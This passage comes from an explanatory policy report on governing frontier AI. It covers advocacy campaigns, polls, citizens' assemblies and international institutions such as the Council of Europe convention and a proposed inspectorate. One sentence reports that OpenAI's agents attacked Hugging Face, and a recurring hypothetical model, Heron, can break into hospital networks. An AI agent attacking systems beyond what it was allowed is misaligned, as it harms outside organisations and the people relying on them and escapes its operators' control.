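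A larger weakness is that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal took effect. If they stopped a profitable release as directors of the nonprofit, they would have to explain the decision to shareholders as directors of the company. A committee drawn from such a nonprofit board is not independent by the strict definition. The states required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

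It is unclear how much credit the campaigners deserve. Neither state's document mentions them, and Delaware opened its review in October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans. OpenAI changed course within weeks of an open letter from Not For Private Gain, but the attorneys general had also been pressing it privately. Eyes On OpenAI did not get the independent charity it wanted. Charity law also gave the states this power only over a developer that had started as a charity, so they could not use it to put a safety committee in charge of Google's releases, for example.

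### Subpoenas to critics

While the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was trying to block it in a lawsuit against the company. OpenAI used that case to subpoena some of its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project (a small watchdog) and the San Francisco Foundation (a member of Eyes On OpenAI). Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home. The subpoena covered communications about SB 53, which was then before the legislature.

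Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was working with him. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the brief, since a court may want to know whether one side is paying a supposedly neutral group. It is a much weaker justification for subpoenaing the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the lawsuit, or for seeking messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and acknowledged that doing so might risk his career.

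A subpoena can hurt a small organisation even if it has nothing to hide. A hundred hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour would cost $60,000, which might be a year's salary for one of its staff. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the group after it was subpoenaed.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later recorded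 1,324.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this choice because people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary could still agree to prepare for one. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an AI that builds better AIs to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race.

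Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a letter demanding the right to criticise their companies, and The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The hundredfold increase suggests that concern has spread, but it exaggerates how much braver employees have become, because the earlier signatories were challenging their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2026 letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

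The letter is therefore only partly an act of civil society. It is good evidence of what people close to the research believe, but weak evidence that they would resist their employers. The signatories asked the government to act and demanded nothing from the companies, although John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he wanted developers to start designing the tools voluntarily.

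Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* objects that the right time to intervene was before companies had invested billions, and doubts that the Trump administration would listen. Trump later threatened companies that tried to slow down. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, who could help verify a slowdown. The letter may not have influenced them, though, because both had talked about pacing AI before it appeared.

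### Outside Europe and North America

Most of these campaigns took place in rich countries where critics can usually speak safely. To look beyond these countries, CIVICUS reviewed existing research, surveyed its members, interviewed seven experts and held a discussion with representatives of eight organisations. Of the 293 survey respondents, only 17 per cent, or about 50 organisations, said they tried to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to but did not, and nearly half did no such work. Organisations chose whether to answer, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true share among CIVICUS's members could be even lower.

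A lack of money and expertise was a common obstacle. A Ugandan group could not afford to attend the conferences where officials discuss AI. A Nigerian respondent said that the country lacked experts who could audit a company's system, so campaigners could not credibly challenge it. Secrecy made this worse. Forty-five per cent of respondents complained that organisations did not disclose when or how they used AI, and 38 per cent that developers did not explain how their systems worked.

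Political pressure can stop advocacy on AI altogether. An organisation in Afghanistan told CIVICUS that it did none because of restrictions and security concerns. Others feared that a government would close them down if they criticised its surveillance. Only 7.2 per cent of the world's people live in countries where CIVICUS rates civic freedom as "open" or merely "narrowed".

Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, said that funding is plentiful for groups that want to work with AI companies or help write safety rules, but disappears when they ask whether the police or welfare offices should use AI at all. She also warned that her government could use new regulatory powers for surveillance, but that companies would become too powerful without regulation. These two risks are a practical argument for Bengio's view that no single body should be in charge.

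Brazil shows that campaigners can succeed with fewer resources than the industry. Civil society groups opposed an early AI bill that companies favoured and helped win a stronger alternative based on human rights. Brazil had not enacted the new bill when CIVICUS finished its study, and companies were still pressing legislators to change it.

International meetings are harder to influence. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* lists several barriers, including travel costs, strict visa rules, the dominance of English and the lack of ways to take part online. Coalitions can share some of these burdens. After the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, five coalitions combined their recommendations in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). But a joint report has to condense the views of hundreds of groups, and a small organisation in South Sudan, for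 example, may not find its own views reflected in it.

### Whom the organisations represent

Nobody elects most of these organisations, and as Erman and Furendal argue, a good cause does not authorise anyone to decide for other people. A common reply is that campaigners do not decide anything. Encode could argue for SB 53, but legislators had to vote for it and could face voters afterwards. This reply is weaker when officials invite a few charities to a meeting and then claim to have consulted the public. Some organisations have a mandate from their members. Film and television writers elect the leaders of their guild and voted on the contract that ended the strike, though this mandate does not extend to people outside the union.

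Dependence on a few donors is a more serious problem. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Large gifts can protect a group from companies and governments, but they also let one rich person decide which concerns get full-time staff. Publishing the names of large donors would help the public judge this influence and give companies less reason to subpoena the information. In repressive countries, however, disclosure could expose donors to retaliation, so regulators there should not be able to demand it.

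Organisations also disagree about which harms matter most. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru and three other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Groups worried about catastrophe answer that a disaster could be irreversible, so waiting until it happens would be too late.

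Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this dispute in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The two camps therefore do not seem to be competing for a fixed amount of public concern. The experiments did not measure legislators' time or donors' money, which are more limited.

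The two camps can also want the same thing. Members of Eyes On OpenAI worried about children, jobs and the misuse of charitable money, while Not For Private Gain concentrated on the safe development of AGI. Both wanted directors who could put the public before shareholders, and they could ask for this without agreeing on which dangers mattered most.

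## Asking the public directly

Governments and companies can use opinion polls, ballots or assemblies of residents chosen by lot to ask people what they want, instead of relying on campaign groups to speak for the public.

### What people say they want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but majorities of both said it was developing too quickly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half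 said the same of promoting innovation.

That autumn, a Wall Street Journal poll found support for stronger measures. Austin reports that 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. If one question covered both pauses, some of the 63 per cent may have favoured them only because they dislike data centres.

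People elsewhere also want regulation, but differ in how much they trust their governments to provide it. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study in which 71 per cent of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary. Two years later, a KPMG study in 47 countries found 70 per cent. In the earlier study, 86 per cent of Chinese respondents were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent of Americans and 45 per cent of Britons. Some Chinese respondents may not have felt free to criticise their government, but trust also varies widely among free countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, 89 per cent of Indians and 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI well.

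### How wording changes the answer

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67 per cent in favour of a pause. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and gave no argument against it. A CNBC poll in October 2026 included the danger of falling behind China as a reason to continue, and 52 per cent wanted a pause, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Wording may explain only part of this gap, because the polls were 14 months apart and only one was limited to registered voters.

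Voters can favor caution even when a poll question mentions China. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. A "careful approach" is easier to support than a pause because it does not require anyone to stop development.

| Poll | Who answered, and when | The choice | Result |
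|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| CNBC | 1,000 registered voters, October 2026 | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52%, 32% |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
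| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67%, 16%, with 17% unsure |

Some survey questions are worded in a way that discourages one of the answers. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that only 23 per cent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI quickly "even at the price of mistakes". Few people would say they wanted mistakes, even if they favoured fast development.

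The same people can also seem moderate or radical depending on the question. The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters in September 2026 whether they supported or opposed building AI data centres in the United States. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 61 per cent were opposed, but only 38 per cent supported a total ban on building more. Citing the 61 per cent as support for a ban would overstate that support by 23 points.

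Many people also answer without knowing much about the subject. In a survey by Quinnipiac University (2025), 12 per cent of Americans said they knew a great deal about AI and 35 per cent a good amount. Even these people may know little about how developers test a frontier model. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. People may similarly improvise when asked about unfamiliar AI policies, so the wording of a question could easily change their answers.

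Opinions can also conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down even more, perhaps under an agreement. But voters are divided on working with other countries. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that in May, 51 per cent said the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent said it should act independently.

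### Ballots on data centres

Elections test whether people will act on their opinions. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures on restricting data centres that were on ballots in ten states in November 2026, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, although other trackers counted the measures differently.

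Most of the Ohio measures were binding. Trenton voters banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80 per cent in favour. Piqua voters passed a similar ban and removed three city commissioners from office. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also lists less restrictive measures, such as a rule in Perry requiring developers to post a bond to back their promises of jobs and tax revenue before they receive tax incentives.

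These votes are weak evidence of what people want done about frontier models. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults about data centres in their communities and had opponents explain their views in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28 per cent of respondents, quality of life by 15 per cent and utility bills by 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Someone who happily uses a chatbot every day might still vote against a noisy data centre that raises her electricity bill.

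CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in its exit polls that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them.

How much AI mattered in the congressional elections depends on how pollsters measured it. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll 23 per cent of voters called data centres and AI "crucial" to their choice and another 33 per cent a "major" factor. Yet the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters named AI and data centres as their most important issue. Both findings can be true, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. The exit poll suggests that AI could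 influence many votes, and the October poll that few people would choose a candidate for that reason alone.

Local votes also have limited power over developers. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, and a company can build elsewhere. A shortage of sites might slow the industry, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide ban on large data centres and had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. The requirement is a tenth of the votes cast for governor, and unusually high turnout will probably raise it from 413,387 to more than 459,000 (WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026)).

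### What a poll cannot settle

A large majority supports regulation, but the public is divided over who should regulate. When Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, 28 per cent picked the technology industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. A month later, 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Neither party had a clear mandate in the AP-NORC poll, in which 39 per cent of adults trusted neither to handle AI well.

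People answering polls also rarely have to consider the drawbacks of what they ask for. A regulator can't work out from the answer "too fast" whether to hold back Heron, the hypothetical model that can break into hospital networks, for a month or a year. To decide, the regulator has to compare the danger to patients with the model's benefits and the chance that a rival will release something similar. A pollster could describe all this in a question, but few people would think it through in the half-minute a survey allows. Poll results are useful as a warning to politicians who ignore public concern, but much less useful for drafting a law.

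### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people time to learn about a question before they answer it. A parliament could ask one, for example, to recommend how dangerous a model must be before a regulator has to block it.

The organisers begin by inviting people at random. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. They then chose 110 of the volunteers by lot, matching the group to the population by age, sex, education, ethnicity and region, among other things.

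This balancing matters because a simple draw can leave people out. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, each randomly chosen person has a 95 per cent chance of not belonging to it, so the chance that a group of 100 includes none of its members is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The group would include two or fewer about 12 per cent of the time, although a proportional share would be five. For a minority of 1 per cent, the chance of having no members in the group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

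Self-selection distorts an assembly's membership more than chance does. If 30 per cent of adults have degrees, and graduates are twice as likely as others to accept an invitation, 46 per cent of the volunteers will be graduates. Inviting more people would not correct this, but reserving 30 of the 100 seats for graduates would. People who already worry about a subject may also be more willing to spend weekends discussing it, so Climate Assembly UK also balanced its members by their level of concern about climate change. An AI assembly could balance its members by their views on AI.

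Balancing cannot guarantee every group a seat, because a country has far more than 100 small minorities. Organisers must decide which characteristics matter, and one person from a minority cannot express all its members' views.

Members then receive a written briefing and hear from experts who disagree. For Heron, these might include a hospital's head of security, an engineer from the developer and a doctor who wants to use the model. Members question the experts and discuss the evidence in groups of about eight, with a facilitator who stops the most confident people from dominating. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a warning by the linguist Serge Sharoff that deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. Finally, members draft recommendations and vote on them, usually in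 secret. Publishing the vote shares would show parliament whether a proposal had passed by 90 votes to 10 or by 51 to 49.

A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, uses similar briefings and discussions but does not ask the group to agree on anything. Researchers survey the participants before and after to measure how their individual opinions change. They can also survey a comparable group that did not take part, to check whether the discussion or some outside event caused the change.

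### How much power the public received

Ovadya and colleagues grade such exercises by how much power an authority hands over. Their scale runs from L0, where the authority decides alone, to L5, where the public also decides, through such processes, when and how to use them. They designed the scale for companies and regulators, but it also fits the votes on data centres.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
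|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | A company writes its own rules |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes | Monroeville, Ohio, held an advisory vote on allowing data centres |
| L2 | Produces a decision that stands unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | A company adopts an assembly's rules unless they fail a published test |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Trenton's voters banned large data centres |
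| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition is met | Grove City, Ohio, must hold a vote on any development above certain limits on land, power or water |
| L5 | Also decides when and how public processes are used | A system of elected and randomly chosen bodies governs a developer's safety rules |

AI companies' own exercises have stayed near the bottom of this scale. Anthropic used the principles it collected from the American public in 2023 to train a research model, and later used one of them in a model it released to customers. Ovadya and colleagues say this was arguably a step from L0 to L1. It would have been L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would accept or reject the results. OpenAI's 2023 programme, which funded ten teams to test ways of collecting public views, was also L1.

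In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to difficult requests. It compared their choices with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, then changed some passages and rejected other changes. The participants influenced the rules, which is more than many consultations achieve. But they did not deliberate with each other, and OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered, so the exercise was advisory (L1). In November that year Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran another advisory exercise, a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, with participants from the United States and India.

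Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, held a public consultation in 2026 on its rules for those models. Such a consultation is also L1, unless the company commits in advance to adopt the results or to reject them only on fixed grounds.

Governments have not gone much further on AI. In early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI policy over three weekends. Negotiators had agreed on the content of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could advise on later policy but came too late to affect Europe's most important AI law.

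Meta's Oversight Board shows that a body can reach a high level without being democratic. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on individual posts at L4 because they are binding and routine, but note that the board was not designed to represent the public. They also warn against giving binding power to a process with poorly informed or unrepresentative participants, since this could lock in a bad decision. An authority might therefore start by asking the public only for advice, then give the process more power as it improves.

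### Cost, framing and decoration

Assemblies are expensive compared with polls. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,700 per member. That is a small price for advice on a national law, but holding an assembly on every model would be wasteful. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing a decision is stronger when it affects outsiders who cannot opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the expense. A rule on catastrophic risk meets these conditions, but the tone of a chatbot's jokes probably does not.

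Time is a harder constraint than money. Climate Assembly UK met from January to May, but a developer might release Heron within a week. An assembly could be more useful if it set a standard in advance, such as the greatest risk to hospitals that the public would accept, and left the regulator to apply it to each model.

Organisers can also steer the result by choosing the question. The Odyssean Institute objects that OpenAI's 2023 programme asked how AI could improve democracy, and so took for granted that people wanted the technology. It also argues that Anthropic's participants knew too little about what they were deciding, since their suggestions included "AI should be more convenient". An assembly could guard against these problems by letting critics of the technology help choose the witnesses, and by letting members call more witnesses and rewrite the question. But somebody must still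 write the first version of the question, and members who have spent a weekend on one set of options may not think of others.

A company or government might hold a consultation for the publicity and then do what it had already planned. President Emmanuel Macron promised the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened others. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

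Ireland had more success by following an assembly with a binding vote. In 2017, its Citizens' Assembly recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion. The government was free to ignore that recommendation, but parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban.

Ovadya and colleagues want democratic processes inside companies as well as in government, partly because companies can respond more quickly than parliaments. But a developer that volunteers to follow an assembly's decision can usually change its mind when the decision becomes expensive. A law could require the developer to publish a response within, say, 60 days and to give reasons for each recommendation it rejects. That would still be L1, because the developer could reject every recommendation.

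## International institutions, existing and proposed

A parliament can regulate developers in its own country, but a model trained abroad can still break into hospital computers there. Governments have responded with a treaty, a series of summits and new meetings at the United Nations. So far, none of these gives an international body the power to order a developer to change or stop a frontier model.

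### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on the subject meant to be legally binding. Countries that join must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to people whose rights a system violates, and consider banning uses they judge incompatible with those rights.

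The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Four more parties must therefore ratify, including at least three member states, since the EU is not one. According to LexBlog, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March 2027, for example, it would take effect on 1 July.

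Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh to explain the delay. A government can easily present itself as a defender of human rights by signing, while ratification may require a parliamentary vote and new laws. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Signing still has some legal effect, since a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose.

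Even in force, the convention would do little to constrain frontier developers. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its rules fully cover public authorities, but each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has promised to apply the main obligations to them, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

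States that join the convention will report to a Conference of the Parties, which will interpret it and monitor how they carry it out. The conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. If the hypothetical Heron shut down a hospital in Oslo, the hospital could not bring a case before the conference against Heron's developer, Northlake.

Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must try to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI. However, Euractiv reported in January 2023 that governments had moved the drafting into a group closed to civil society, at the request of the United States. Other countries can join if the signatories agree unanimously. Uruguay has signed, but no African state has.

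### Meetings, pledges and shared tests

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, which matters most to poorer countries. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of them. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the UN scientific panel together, and the panel must present its findings at each Dialogue meeting.

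The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs' summary acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Their task is harder because they must also lead talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. If the talks succeed, governments will have an agreed list of priorities, but no state will be obliged to act on it.

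The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. At New Delhi in February 2026, more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The summits have thus attracted more countries as their focus has moved away from catastrophic risk.

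*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that, in a separate declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Such promises are easy to break, but they can lead to laws. For example, California now requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies volunteered in Seoul.

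Nine countries and the EU launched a network of government testing institutes in November 2024. China is not a member, and the network cannot demand access to a model. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, which helps them interpret differences in their results. Suppose the British institute found that Heron broke into 30 per cent of test networks and the Japanese institute found 15 per cent. Unless both had used the same test networks and given Heron the same number of attempts, nobody could tell whether either figure was wrong.

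Many countries would struggle to contribute to this work. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were better prepared in their institutions than in testing models or checking compliance. It also found clear gaps in their arrangements for sharing information about risks across borders and rehearsing a joint response.

China is promoting a different organisation. On 16 July 2026 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attending, according to Nemko Digital's *Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China has presented it as a way to spread AI's benefits to developing countries, so it may appeal to governments left out of richer countries' groups.

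| Body | What it can do | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Review how states protect rights from harm by AI | States that ratify it, once it is in force |
| UN Global Dialogue | Let every UN member take part in discussion | Nobody |
| AI summits | Collect public promises from governments and companies | Nobody |
| Network of testing institutes | Agree on methods and run joint tests | Nobody |
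| UN Security Council | Order states to act against a threat to peace | Every UN member, unless a permanent member vetoes the order |

The Security Council has not used its power on frontier AI, but in 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could similarly order states to control a dangerous kind of AI. But the United States and China can both veto its decisions, so it is unlikely to act against a developer from either country.

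### The Finnish and Norwegian declaration

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint declaration at the UN, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission.

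The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement) and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

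The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the declaration does not call for a slowdown. The declaration is also not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Even crossing an agreed threshold would only trigger a meeting. If the threshold were the ability to break into a quarter of hospital networks, Heron would cross it and ministers would meet, but the American government could still let Northlake release the model.

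The United States, China, Britain and France, where all the leading developers have their headquarters, were absent from the launch. Italy and Poland had not signed either, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The United States and China have since agreed to hold their own talks on AI.

Stubb would prefer an agency within the UN, similar to the one for atomic energy. But he told Politico that the form should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN's name, according to Enikos' *AI*. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take it up, because they are more focused than the UN. They are also more exclusive. The G7 has no African member, and of the African governments that signed the declaration, South Africa's has its own seat in the G20 but Kenya's does not. Guterres supported exploring a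 new institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The declaration has support from several continents, but some signatories, such as the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, do not answer to voters.

### Four designs

The leaders did not describe how their institution would work. Researchers have been more specific, and most of their proposals resemble one of four designs.

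| Design | What it needs | What it decides | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | States' declarations of large data centres and training runs, and its inspectors' own findings | Whether the declarations are accurate and complete | The agency reports it to the Security Council or to other members |
| Certification of countries | Audits of each country's laws and regulators | Whether a country's oversight meets a common standard | Other countries refuse its AI products and stop selling it AI chips |
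| Joint laboratory | Member states' money, computers and scientists | What to build, and who may use it | It loses access to the laboratory's work |
| Limit on training | Records of AI chips and of how developers use them | Where the limit lies, and any exceptions | Members apply trade restrictions or other penalties in the treaty |

### An inspectorate like the atomic agency

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). People who make this common comparison often overestimate the IAEA's powers.

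When governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, it could inspect only the reactors and materials that states placed under its supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required member countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while passing these inspections, and the agency learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997, 40 years after the agency's founding, its board approved an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

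The protocol binds only states that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. A government can reject individual inspectors, and inspectors cannot enter a country by force. The agency cannot fine anyone or close a reactor. If its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the Security Council.

North Korea shows both the value and the limits of this system. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, which gave other governments a warning. But North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

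An AI inspectorate could require states to declare their largest data centres. Its inspectors would count the chips at Northlake's site, compare them with the declaration and examine records of the training run that produced Heron. They would also need expert evaluators, because they could not learn from even an accurate chip count what harm Heron could do to a hospital. Their search would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, because a model's weights can be copied without leaving physical traces like those that nuclear material leaves in soil.

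The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept only the inspections they volunteer for. Copying this exemption for the leading AI powers would be a serious mistake, because inspectors would go to Kenya and Norway while the United States and China could keep them out of the data centres that matter most.

Every member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has one vote in its General Conference, but a 35-member board makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing board designates 13 members of the next board, chiefly countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. An AI agency could reserve more seats for states that have no developers but share the risk. Many poorer countries accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and AI inspections could likewise come with access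 to models, computing power or training for local evaluators.

Citizens have much less influence. Parliaments usually approve the treaty, but detailed inspection results are confidential, so voters rarely learn enough to judge them. An AI agency could publish which states had refused access and for how long without exposing company secrets. Parliaments could also question their country's board member before important votes.

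### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adequate rules and a regulator that enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of products that contained AI from uncertified countries or were made with it. They could also refuse to sell specialised AI chips to those countries.

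This gives governments a reason to regulate even if they care little about the danger. Suppose Northlake sells $20 billion of services a year, following the standard costs it $1 billion, and it threatens to move to an uncertified country. Ignoring its other costs, moving pays only if less than 5 per cent of its sales are in countries that would then bar it. If the scheme covered 60 per cent of its sales, Northlake would lose $12 billion in sales to save $1 billion in costs.

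Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States carries out its own assessments. In May 2021 American officials decided that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of the international standard. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American flights but not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating after changing its law.

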